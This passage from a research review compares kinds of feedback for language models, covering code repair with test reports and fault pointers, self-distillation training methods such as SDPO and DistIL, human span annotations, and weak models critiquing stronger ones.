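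### Why ten lines help

In the ten-candidate version, the language model writes one revision for each of the ten most suspicious lines. FLARE runs all ten on the public tests and keeps the one that passes the most tests for the next round. The faulty line is among the top ten 89% of the time and ranks first 67% of the time, and the tests can discard many of the revisions that targeted the wrong line. This works partly because the programs are short. The failed programs shown in the paper have a few dozen lines at most, so ten guesses cover a good part of each.

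Some of the improvement also comes from having more attempts. With the test report alone, going from one candidate to ten added 8.0 points on LiveCodeBench and 5.7 on BigCodeBench, even though the candidates weren't given different suspicious lines. With both the test report and a suspicious line, the same increase in candidates added 10.3 and 11.1 points.

Even a correct pointer leaves many programs broken. Yao and colleagues inspected 418 final programs that were still wrong. They attributed 253 of the failures to the model's reasoning, which typically lacked the algorithm the task needed, and another 88 to misreading the task. *RGFL* (2026) studied a different repair system and found that supplying the right lines fixed only 33 of 175 failed repairs where the system had chosen the wrong ones.

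### What a test report adds to "wrong"

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the missing comparison with a bare verdict in *FeedbackEval*. They gave five models 572 faulty Python programs and one chance to repair each, with different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Average repaired |
|---|---|
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 53.1% |
| Test report | 57.9% |
| Warnings from a program that checks code without running it | 49.2% |
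| Hints from a model that had not seen the solution | 48.8% |
| Hints from a model that had seen the solution | 62.9% |

The details in the test report thus added about 5 points over the bare verdict. Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) and found a difference of 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 4.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On their own small set of Java programs with logic errors, the two kinds of feedback did not differ significantly.

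Hints from a model that hadn't seen the solution did worse than the bare verdict. In the rubric experiment by Yen and colleagues, critiques from an uninformed critic were about as good as the verdict, so in neither case did a critic without privileged information improve on "wrong". (Whether such critiques help human code reviewers is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

The usefulness of a test report depends on how the program failed. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, studied models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on two sets of short Python problems. The models fixed 50 to 67% of the programs that crashed because of an undefined name on one set and 25 to 55% on the other. They fixed only 4 to 24% and 7 to 35% of the programs that ran but gave a wrong answer. McAndrews attributes the gap to the traceback, the error message Python prints after a crash, which gives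 the undefined name and the line that used it. A wrong answer produces only a symptom, such as "expected 5, got 3".

That explanation is plausible, but an undefined name may also be easier to fix regardless of the message. McAndrews did not test whether naming the faulty line would help with wrong answers. Even an exact message was not always enough. On two problems, every model kept using the same nonexistent name despite the traceback.

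In this study, the verdict also protected programs that were already correct. When McAndrews made the models revise every program, passing or not, the general-purpose models broke 43 to 62% of the correct ones, and a model specialized in code broke 14%.

For wrong answers, a better description of the symptom can help without pointing to any line. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) restated failed tests as violations of a general property. For a sorting program, one such property is that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, models solved 28.1% unaided, 32.0% after one revision with the ordinary failed test, and 36.2% when the feedback described the same failure as a violated property. This feedback is closer to an explanation than to a pointer, since it gives the rule that the output broke and leaves the model to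 find the fault in the code.

An overseer may be able to state such a property even if it cannot solve the problem. On 34 hard problems, one model wrote a correct program 32.4% of the time but verified a solution correctly 76.5% of the time. In the full system, a model writes the properties from the task description, discards any that contradict the public tests, and reports the shortest input that exposes a violation. On easy LiveCodeBench problems, feedback based on the shortest failing input raised accuracy by 13.2 points, compared with 9.1 points for the longest.

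### Repairing or starting again

All these methods show the model its failed program, which may not be a good idea. Yao and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write ten fresh programs per task and kept the one that passed the most public tests. This solved 63.43% of the tasks in LiveCodeBench and 62.02% of those in BigCodeBench, more than either the suspicious line or the test report did alone with ten candidates per round. Only the line and the report together did better, by three tasks on LiveCodeBench and 7.6 points on BigCodeBench.

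Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested whether locating the fault helps models repair code, using randomly chosen lines as a placebo. Models with 24 to 32 billion parameters had 16 attempts at each failed program under three conditions: rewriting the lines that the failing tests implicated, rewriting an equally long stretch chosen at random, or writing a new program without seeing the old one. In the main group of three models, fresh attempts succeeded 10.1% of the time, edits at the implicated lines 4.4%, and edits at random lines 1.1%. The advantage of starting again was statistically reliable in two of the three models, and a fourth model, tested separately, also showed it. Editing the implicated lines was not reliably better than editing random ones within any single model.

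The edits typically covered a single line, and in 48.9% of attempts at the suspicious place the model reproduced exactly the text Jha had removed. Widening the edit to about five lines nearly eliminated these exact copies, but fresh attempts still did better. The result is therefore evidence against confining a model to the suspicious line, a restriction FLARE does not impose.

Jha also found that tests could rarely supply a pointer. Of 488 failed programs, only 44 failed a public test that narrowed the problem to a small enough stretch of code. Another 212 passed every public test and failed only hidden ones. FLARE would have accepted those programs as finished, no matter how well its small model could rank their lines.

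*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used much smaller models to separate the effect of the failed program from that of the test results. Showing a model only its failed program worked worse than letting it start again. Adding facts from the executed tests made up the loss, so that this approach and starting again each solved 26 of 290 difficult cases. In these models, the test results seem mainly to have offset the harm of seeing the failed code.

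### Agents that find the place themselves

The experiments so far used short programs. A pointer should be worth more in a large software project, where the faulty code might be in any of thousands of files, though current coding agents can search the project and run tests themselves. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) gave the output of six recent localization tools to agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the agents fixed slightly fewer bugs with the pointers than without them. The changes ranged from −4.45 to +0.40 points, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

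Without any pointer, the agents opened a file that needed changing in 89 to 99% of cases. The tools mostly helped them find one sooner. When a tool named only wrong files, the agents usually started with those, but in most settings more than half later found a file that needed changing.

Wrong pointers still made repairs less successful. The largest drop from a complete miss came when one tool gave GPT-5.6 Luna no correct location for 106 bugs, and the model's success on those bugs fell from 60.4% to 48.1%. On the 351 bugs where the tool's first location was correct, success rose only from 79.2% to 80.1%. If every bug had the same gain and loss, the tool would have to be right about 93% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. The balance was much better in *PATCHEVAL* (2025), where three models repaired security flaws. Correct lines raised the average number of repairs from 46.3 to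 54.3, and wrong lines lowered it to 42.7, so the lines would have to be right only about 31% of the time.

Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna true locations from the developers' fixes, to remove the effect of wrong pointers. They also tested a description of the bug's cause, written by a coding agent that could see the fix but was told to leave out locations and repairs. The figures are percentages of bugs fixed, from one run each.

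| Guidance | Ordinary bug reports | Same reports without location clues | Reports with images | Larger bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 68.4 | 33.3 | 50.2 |
| True location | 76.2 | 73.0 | 35.2 | 53.8 |
| Cause | 77.8 | 75.4 | 40.0 | 52.9 |
| Location and cause | 80.0 | 81.4 | 42.1 | 52.9 |

The true location helped on all four sets, but by less than 5 points. It helped more when the bug report contained fewer clues. The cause helped more than the location on three of the sets, and giving both worked best on those three. An overseer would need to understand the bug to describe its cause, and here the agent that wrote the description had already seen the fix.

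A bug's location is also less definite than these comparisons imply. When an agent fixed the same bug more than once, its patches changed different lines in about 40% of cases. For 20 to 29% of the bugs, the developers' fix only added new lines, so the original program contained no wrong line to point to.

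## Training on feedback: pass or fail, a reference solution, or a step-by-step critique

In the repair experiments, the model had the feedback in its prompt when it wrote the new answer. An overseer who cannot comment on every answer needs the improvement to last after the comments stop. This requires changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Reinforcement learning can do this with verdicts alone. Since early 2026, many researchers have turned to self-distillation to train models on written comments.

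### One model, with and without the feedback

Self-distillation uses one model in two roles. The student is given only the problem and writes an answer. The self-teacher is the same model with the feedback added to its prompt. It assigns a probability to each token in the student's answer rather than writing its own, and training compares these probabilities with the student's.

If x is the problem, c the feedback and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the student's answer, the comparison at token t is the log-likelihood ratio

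Aₜ = log π(yₜ | x, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives the token. A negative value means that the feedback made the token less likely. A value of zero means that it made no difference.

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, a blog post by the AI company Gensyn, applies this to FizzBuzz, a programming exercise in which a program counts to n but replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". Line 4 of the faulty program contains the condition `i % 3 = 0 and i % 5 == 0`, which Python rejects because the first comparison needs a double equals sign. The feedback reports a syntax error in line 4 and suggests "==". When Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, rescored the program with this feedback in its prompt, most probabilities barely changed, and the largest changes were around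 the bug.

Suppose the student gave the single equals sign a probability of 0.6 and the self-teacher gives it 0.03. Then Aₜ is log(0.03 / 0.6), or about −3. For a token that both give a probability of 0.98, Aₜ is 0.

Training then closes the gap between the two sets of predictions by minimising the loss

L = average over answers of Σₜ D( π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ).

Here π(· | …) is the set of predictions for every possible next token, and D measures how far apart two sets of predictions are, usually with a form of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each update changes only the student's predictions, because otherwise the model could close the gap by learning to ignore the feedback.

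With one common choice of D, the update has the same form as in reinforcement learning, with Aₜ in place of the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that scores each attempt against its group's average, gives every token in an attempt the same value. In a failed FizzBuzz program, GRPO would penalize the correct loop as heavily as the stray equals sign.

Feedback that points clearly to a fault concentrates the training signal there, because most of a nearly correct answer is unrelated to the fault. Feedback about line 4 should not change the model's predictions for line 9, so the student's and self-teacher's predictions match there and training leaves line 9 alone. The FizzBuzz feedback, however, both points to the fault and suggests the fix.

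### Three training signals compared

In the paper behind the blog post, Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared three signals for training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics:

- **Pass or fail.** GRPO scored eight attempts at each problem as right or wrong.
- **Reference solution.** The self-teacher read a complete worked solution from the dataset.
- **Step-by-step critique.** The self-teacher read comments on the student's own attempt by QwQ-32B, a larger model that served as the critic and did not change during training.

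They used 282 problems for training and 30 for testing. The student had solved each problem in fewer than 5 of 16 attempts, and the critic could solve all of them. In the test, the trained models answered each problem 12 times without feedback.

| Training signal | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct | At least one of 12 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
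| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

On average accuracy, the critique beat the pass-or-fail reward by 16 points and the reference solution by 5. Each method was tested on 30 problems with 12 answers per problem, so the 5-point lead is 19 more correct answers out of 360. In the last column, the critique led the reference solution by one problem. Kara and Ersoy used the same 30 problems to pick the best moment in training for each method and measure, so the scores are probably all somewhat too high.

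The critique first judged each step of the model's attempt and identified the first wrong one. It then repeated the correct steps, corrected the wrong one, and continued to the correct final answer. The experiment therefore compares two ways of giving the model a full solution, one of which follows the model's own attempt up to the first error.

The critic also had the reference solution, and one of the paper's examples shows how much the critic relied on it. The problem asks how many solutions the equation 2x + 3y = 763 has. The student looked for integer solutions and answered that there are infinitely many, which is right for the question as worded. The reference solution counts only non-negative integers and gets 127. The critic marked step 4 as wrong for ignoring this restriction, which the problem doesn't mention. Without the reference solution, the critic would have had no reason to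 mark that step wrong.

Kara and Ersoy argue that the critique works better because a reference solution differs from the student's attempt almost everywhere, in method, notation and wording. In their examples, the reference solution lowered the probability of tokens throughout the attempt, even when the attempt was correct. The critique raised the probability of the correct steps and lowered it sharply around the wrong one. When an attempt was hopeless from the start, the critic wrote a whole new solution, and the two signals looked much the same.

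How much of the student's text the critic repeated also mattered. When the critic approved a correct solution without repeating it, the self-teacher favored other wordings and lowered the probability of correct tokens. When the critic quoted a wrong step in full before correcting it, the self-teacher tended to copy the quotation, which made the error more likely. *Feedback That Backfires* found the same copying with failed tool calls. These observations come from individual examples, and Kara and Ersoy did not train on feedback that only points to the error, such as "look at step 14". But the examples suggest that such feedback could work well in a request for a revision and poorly in self-distillation, where the self-teacher would have no wording for the correct steps or the correction.

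### Process and outcome supervision

Kara and Ersoy describe their critique as an implicit form of process supervision, which scores each step, in contrast to outcome supervision of the final answer alone. Researchers usually train a separate reward model to produce the step scores. They take the labels from people, or estimate them by continuing the solution many times from each step and counting how often it ends correctly. (Probes, which a later section covers, can supply a reward for individual claims.)

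Self-distillation doesn't need step labels or a reward model, but it needs a critic that can write a good critique of every attempt. As a result, the critique took the most resources to produce of the three signals. A reference solution may also come from a strong model, but training can reuse it for every attempt at the same problem.

A step label gives less information than Kara and Ersoy's critique because it marks a step as wrong without correcting it. They didn't test labels alone, so their result doesn't show whether locating the error would have been enough.

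### Why a reference solution rarely locates the error

A self-teacher with the reference solution has all the information it needs to find the student's mistake. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested whether its predictions reflect the mistake in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. They collected wrong solutions to logic puzzles and competition mathematics, and had two strong models confirm where the errors were. They measured how much the self-teacher's predictions changed just after the first error, compared with places in the same solution where nothing was wrong.

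The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B, in standard deviations. "Shift" is the size of the change in its predictions, which should be positive if the signal locates the error. "Push" is the change in the log-probability of what the student wrote, which should be negative if the signal discourages the error.

| Added to the self-teacher's prompt | Logic puzzles: shift / push | Easier mathematics: shift / push | Harder mathematics: shift / push |
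|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 / +0.11 | +0.14 / −0.14 | +0.07 / +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 / −0.62 | +0.99 / −0.90 | +0.78 / −0.54 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16 / −0.07 | +0.25 / −0.14 | +0.18 / −0.07 |

When given the reference solution, the self-teacher hardly responded to the errors. On the harder mathematics problems, it even made the student's wrong text slightly more likely. Its signal failed to separate right solutions from wrong ones for the same problem, so it did not reliably provide even the information in a pass-or-fail verdict.

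Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that finding an error takes a search, which a model that only scores existing text never carries out. A critic has to search to write down what is wrong. The critics in the experiment read the same reference solution as the self-teacher, so they had no extra information about the problem. Most of the improvement, though, depended on using GPT-5.2, a far stronger model, as the critic. Its critiques quoted a passage within five sentences of a real error for 57 to 67% of the wrong solutions, compared with 18 to 21% for Qwen3-1.7B's own critiques.

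They also split GPT-5.2's critiques into the quotation of the faulty sentence and the reason it was wrong. The quotation contributed most to locating the error, and the reason contributed most to discouraging it. In self-distillation, a pointer alone may therefore show the model where to change without pushing it away from the mistake. However, this experiment measured the training signal, and a clearer signal may not produce a better model.

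### Training on test reports

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) introduced one of the most influential versions of the method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO needs no separate critic. For programming problems, its feedback consists of test reports, such as a runtime error with a line number, and any successful attempts the model made at the same problem in the same batch.

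On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. In a shorter run, SDPO reached 39.9% with test reports alone, 42.6% with successful attempts alone and 48.3% with both.

SDPO also did better than GRPO when the environment returned only right-or-wrong verdicts, averaging 70.2% on science questions and tool use against GRPO's 66.6%. As feedback, the self-teacher received an attempt at the same question that had been judged correct. Both methods had the same verdicts, so the gain came from how SDPO used them.

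Part of the gain on programming did not depend on locating errors either. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token values into a single value for each attempt, SDPO lost some accuracy but still beat GRPO. SDPO depended on the model's ability to interpret feedback. It helped larger models more than smaller ones, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO.

### Whether the gains carry over to new problems

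SDPO's programming score was measured on problems the model had trained on. Hübotter and colleagues had held out half of each problem's tests from training, but no entire problems. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with half of the problems reserved for testing. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy after 200 training steps.

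| Model | SDPO, practised problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO taught the models to solve the practised problems without feedback, but this did not help them with new ones. GRPO, which used only verdicts, produced modest gains on new problems in all three models. SDPO likely didn't help with new problems because its self-teacher often reads a working program for the same problem, so the student can learn that program instead of a general skill. After SDPO training, the models also wrote fewer distinct solutions to each problem.

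In these experiments, self-distillation with SDPO often made the model better at new questions in the subject it had practised but worse in other areas. Training Qwen3-8B on chemistry with SDPO raised its accuracy on other chemistry questions from 41.3% to 77.7% but lowered its average accuracy in the other four areas by 16.6 points. GRPO raised chemistry accuracy less, to 68.9%, but also raised the average in the other areas by 1.6 points. Training on biology, physics or materials science gave the same pattern. Training on tool use was the exception, as SDPO raised average accuracy in the other areas by 0.9 points and GRPO lowered it by 2.1.

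Adhinarta and colleagues also examined self-distillation from reference solutions, the method that Kara and Ersoy adapted. In the original recipe, the student answers directly, while the self-teacher runs in "thinking mode", reasoning at length before it answers. The reference solution barely changed the self-teacher's predictions. Most of the improvement came from teaching the student to behave as it would in thinking mode. Kara and Ersoy used the same pairing, so thinking mode may account for part of their 16-point lead over GRPO. It cannot explain the 5-point lead over the reference solution, because both conditions used thinking mode.

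If the content of a reference solution matters so little, a wrong solution should work nearly as well. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) found that on math problems, with and without images, it made little difference whether the solution from a larger model ended in the right answer. However, when they trained the student to imitate the solutions directly, wrong ones produced a significantly weaker model.

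Self-distillation can also make a model worse. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, tested models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found improvements only under narrow conditions. In other runs, answers grew longer with no benefit, the model steadily declined, or its behaviour collapsed. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that the method can damage how models search for an answer when they reason at length.

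Researchers disagree about whether it is good for training to remove words such as "wait" and "hmm". Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's and contained less circular reasoning, which they counted as an advantage. Adhinarta and colleagues cite several studies in which models that lost such words also became less able to notice and correct mistakes. A self-teacher that has already read the solution has no use for these words, but a student working on a new problem may need them. Critiques seem to make them more likely. In the experiment by Maniparambil and colleagues, a critique by GPT-5.2 made words like "wait" and "but" the most likely next token at 23.9% of positions after an error in the logic puzzles. With the reference solution, the figure was 4.9%, the same as where there was no error.

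### Critiques from a larger model

Song and colleagues designed their method, reinforcement learning from text feedback, for cases where feedback is available only during training. The student, Llama 3.1 8B, makes an attempt, reads a critique by a much larger Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and tries again. The student can learn to make better first attempts in two ways. In self-distillation, it learns to produce its second attempt without the critique. In feedback modelling, it learns to predict the critique.

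Their self-distillation differs from SDPO because it still uses the pass-or-fail verdict. The student learns from each second attempt according to its reward minus the average reward of the *first* attempts. Suppose first attempts succeed 20% of the time and second attempts always succeed. Each second attempt then scores +0.8, whereas comparing second attempts with one another would give each a score of 0 and teach the student nothing.

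The table gives accuracy on the first attempt, in percent, after the critiques have stopped.

| Task | Untrained | Verdicts only | Critiques, ordinary reinforcement learning | Critiques, self-distillation | Critiques, feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
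| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

Both methods beat training on verdicts in every row and more than doubled its accuracy on all three puzzles. Ordinary reinforcement learning with critiques did no better than verdicts on most tasks, although it nearly solved Binary Matrix. The gains over verdicts shrank as the problems became less like those in training, to only 2 to 4 points on the two mathematics tests, but they did not turn into losses as they did with SDPO.

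Song and colleagues also ran self-distillation with the critique replaced by a single sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. The student improved less, both in Knights and Knaves and in mathematics. This is a more direct test of a verdict against richer feedback than the comparison with GRPO, because the rest of the training stayed the same. But the critiques could contain pointers, explanations and corrections. They also came from a model nearly 30 times the student's size, which is the reverse of the situation that overseers of capable models face. (The next section covers what a model can learn from a weaker critic.)

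### When a better teacher makes the student worse

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* sets out three conditions under which self-distillation should help. The first is that the model must do better on average with the feedback than without it. Feedback from a weak overseer may not meet even this condition. In the code-repair experiment by Dai and colleagues, hints from a model that had not seen the solution led to fewer repairs than the sentence "The code is wrong. Please fix it."

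The second condition is that a step toward the teacher must also increase reward. The paper proves that SDPO's loss does not guarantee this, using a choice among three outcomes: excellent (reward 1), mediocre (0.5) and bad (0). The table illustrates the argument with made-up probabilities.

| Outcome | Student | Teacher | Student after an SDPO-style step | Student after a DistIL-style step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
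| Excellent | 2% | 60% | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| Mediocre | 90% | 1% | 82.5% | 81.1% |
| Bad | 8% | 39% | 13.5% | 11.1% |
| Average reward | 0.470 | 0.605 | 0.453 | 0.484 |

The teacher is clearly better than the student, but a small SDPO-style step lowers the student's average reward. The step depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's and student's probabilities, so the excellent outcome gains only a little probability even though the teacher rates it 30 times as likely as the student does. The probability taken from the mediocre outcome goes mostly to the bad one. The paper's own method, DistIL, instead uses forward cross-entropy loss, which moves the student's probabilities in a straight line toward the teacher's. With small enough steps, this raises the average reward whenever the teacher is better, provided the student can represent the change.

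The third condition concerns mistakes that only show up later. SDPO compares the student with the teacher one token at a time and ignores how an early token affects what follows. If the student chooses a bad method in step 3 and the teacher's predictions first differ in step 10, the training signal applies to step 10. DistIL adds a term that carries later disagreement back to the earlier tokens that led to it. In a two-step example with a known best answer, the token-by-token method stops at an average reward of 1/3, while the full method reaches 2/5.

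On four science subjects, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% after five hours of training with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, DistIL scored 48.2% and SDPO 46.7%. The LiveCodeBench comparison held back tests, as SDPO's did, so it is also unclear whether the result would hold on new problems.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained models on 738 mathematics problems so hard that Qwen3-4B had failed each of them 512 times. GRPO, which used pass-or-fail verdicts, left the models unchanged because every attempt got the same score. DistIL, which used complete solutions as feedback, improved the models on most of the separate mathematics tests.

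### What human annotators can supply

In the training experiments discussed so far, programs or models supplied the feedback. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) instead asked human annotators to choose the better of two answers, mark the passages they liked and disliked, and tick reasons from a list. Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the answers, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, without corrections from the annotators. Each new version was paired with the one before it for training, with the new version as the preferred answer.

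Marking passages and giving reasons took little extra time. Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of answers when they did both and chose the better answer, compared with 419 seconds when they only chose. In either case, most of the work was reading two long answers and a source document. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer, and each marked passage produced a training pair.

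Four people then compared answers from the models. The Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons, were 1634 for the model trained on the step-by-step rewrites, 1465 for the model trained on ordinary preferences, and 1383 for the untrained model. On the usual Elo scale, the 169-point gap between the first two means that the first would win about 73% of their comparisons. The evaluation used only 40 prompts, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

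The gain did not depend much on presenting the changes one at a time. A model trained on pairs of original and fully rewritten answers reached 1612, which is not significantly different from 1634. The marks seem to have helped mainly by letting the model write better answers to learn from. Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, but their agreement on which exact passages to mark was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues do not treat the low agreement on passages as error, since nobody had to mark every fault. But it does make a set of marks harder for a second annotator to confirm or dispute than a verdict.

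Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) compared a verdict with a pointer in a study of written feedback for models that process video and text. They had 136 people check descriptions of short video clips in one of four ways: answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, correcting those words, or writing freely. Yes-or-no answers were the fastest, marking words took longer, and correcting or writing freely took longer still. Free text was the most informative at first, but its quality fell below that of marking and correcting in the last quarter of a session of up to 30 minutes, probably because people got tired.

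The researchers then used the feedback to train two video models to judge whether a description was accurate. They also tried having a language model rewrite the simpler kinds of feedback as a full sentence before training. The figures are percentages of correct judgments, with the result for the rewritten feedback given second.

| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video: original / rewritten | Video-LLaVA: original / rewritten |
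|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Yes or no | 80 / 78 | 65 / 26 |
| Wrong words marked | 80 / 76 | 57 / 39 |
| Wrong words corrected | 84 / 85 | 68 / 82 |
| Free text | 90 | 75 |

The verdict did as well as the marked words with one model and 8 points better with the other, and it took much less time. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that a yes or no is unambiguous, while people may disagree about which words are wrong. However, the test used only ten clips. The prompt also included the person's feedback, so in the yes-or-no condition it contained the answer to the question. The scores may reflect how well the models read the feedback more than what they learned from it.

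The results for the rewritten feedback are clearer. The language model turned corrections into useful sentences, but when it had only a verdict or some marked words, it had to guess what the video showed, and its guesses made the training worse. In the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the rewriting model had the source document and the annotator's reasons, so it could work out what belonged in the marked passage.

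## A weak critic guiding a stronger model

In most of the training experiments, the critic was stronger than the model it criticized or had seen the answer. An overseer of a very capable model may have neither advantage, so Jin and colleagues would ask only for a direction for revision. The direction can be vague, as long as it isn't misleading.

### Answer, critique and revision

Jin and colleagues first tested this without training anything. The strong model answered a question, the weak model read the question and answer and wrote a critique, and the strong model revised its answer after reading the critique. They ran these three steps up to 16 times per question.

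Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, was the critic for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, and on IFEval, which tests whether text follows rules a program can check. Qwen3-1.7B was the critic for Qwen3-8B on 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The smaller Qwen model solved only 40% of these problems on its own.

| Test | One attempt: no critique / critique and revision | At least one of 16 correct: no critique / critique and revision |
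|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.51% / 51.99% | 83.84% / 90.40% |
| IFEval | 61.61% / 72.11% | 77.82% / 90.76% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.67% / 75.00% | 86.67% / 90.00% |

Only the gain on IFEval is large. With one attempt, the gain is about three questions out of 198 on GPQA Diamond and two problems out of 60 on AIME.

The second column (pass@16) is easy to overinterpret, especially for GPQA. Its questions have four options, so random guessing would get at least one of 16 answers right 99% of the time. A critique that only made the model switch options could raise this score without making the model better at science. Someone would also still have to identify the correct answer among the 16.

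The comparison also favours the critique because the strong model writes two answers in each chain but only one in each baseline attempt. Eight chains therefore use as many of its answers as 16 baseline attempts. With the number of answers matched this way, critique and revision leads by 2.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 10.2 on IFEval, and trails by one problem on AIME.

### What revision does without a critique

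In the baseline, the model does not revise its answer. A model that rereads its answer might notice on its own that it ignored a word limit, so the gain on IFEval could come from revising rather than from the critique. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique, but some of their other runs bear on the question.

These runs used one critique per question, which the strong model received with each of its first answers. The "best" critique had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" had done the opposite, if the chains contained such a case. On IFEval, the worst-critique run reached 68.29% with one attempt, nearly 7 points above the baseline. A single chain contains only one critique, so "best" and "worst" should not differ there, and the 5.5 points between them may be chance. With 16 chains there were several critiques to choose from, and the worst still gave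 87.99%, compared with 90.94% for the best and 77.82% for the baseline. Revising at all may therefore explain most of the gain on IFEval.

On GPQA Diamond, the choice of critique mattered more. With 16 chains, the best critique gave 92.42% and the worst gave 83.33%, slightly below the baseline. Jin and colleagues take the success of the best critiques as a sign that good advice carries over from one answer to another. If so, the advice didn't help mainly by pointing to a problem in the answer, since it was written about a different one. But the questions are multiple-choice, so a critique that corrected one answer may simply have named the right option.

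Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, did test revision without a critique. Averaged over five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 42.05% to 54.42% when the models revised unaided. It rose only to 48.92% when they used critiques from Llama 2 7B, the smallest of the five. A weak critic without special training was worse than none on this test. These models are old, and the newer ones that Jin and colleagues used might make better critics, but the result shows why the missing comparison with unaided revision matters.

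### Training on the weak critic's comments

Jin and colleagues propose on-policy critique distillation, a training method that applies self-distillation to a weak model's critiques. "On-policy" means that the critiques are of answers the current model has just written. After each pass through the training questions (an epoch), the improved model writes new answers, with new mistakes, and the weak model criticizes those.

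Misleading critiques would do harm, so the method filters them out. The strong model revises its answer using the critique, and the critique enters the training set only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness. For GPQA, checking correctness requires an answer key. So although the weak model writes the critiques, selecting them depends on knowing which answers are correct, and an overseer who cannot judge answers could not do that.

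The correctness check also does not depend on whether the first answer was already right, so a critique can pass without improving anything. *ReCrit* (2026) makes a related objection to training that scores only the final answer, which gives the same score to a model that never solved the problem and one that abandoned a correct answer after criticism. *ReCrit* rewards each of the four possible outcomes separately: right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right and wrong to wrong.

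On IFEval, training raised Phi-4's average accuracy over eight answers (mean@8) from 61.60% to 68.74%, and it was still 68.69% at the last measurement. The model received no critiques during this test and had not trained on the test prompts, so the gain is evidence of near transfer.

The results on science questions were less stable. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 129 GPQA questions, with Qwen3-1.7B as the critic, and tested it on 121 others. Its average accuracy rose from 38.22% to 42.67% by the sixth of ten epochs, then fell to 39.26% by the end. The final gain is about ten more correct answers out of 968. Jin and colleagues report the peak, but an overseer without an answer key would not know to stop training there. Jin and colleagues suggest that weak critiques help less reliably on science questions because each reasoning step has to be right.

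The training results also don't include a run that used only the correctness check. GRPO produces modest gains on new problems from verdicts alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on the content of the critiques.

### Critics trained on the revisions they produce

A weak critic can learn to give better advice. Yu and colleagues trained critics by rewarding them for how good the resulting revisions were. For each answer, the critic writes four critiques, and the model that wrote the answer produces five revisions from each critique. A judge model compares every revision with the original answer, and the reward for a critique is the share of comparisons that its revisions win, with ties counting as half.

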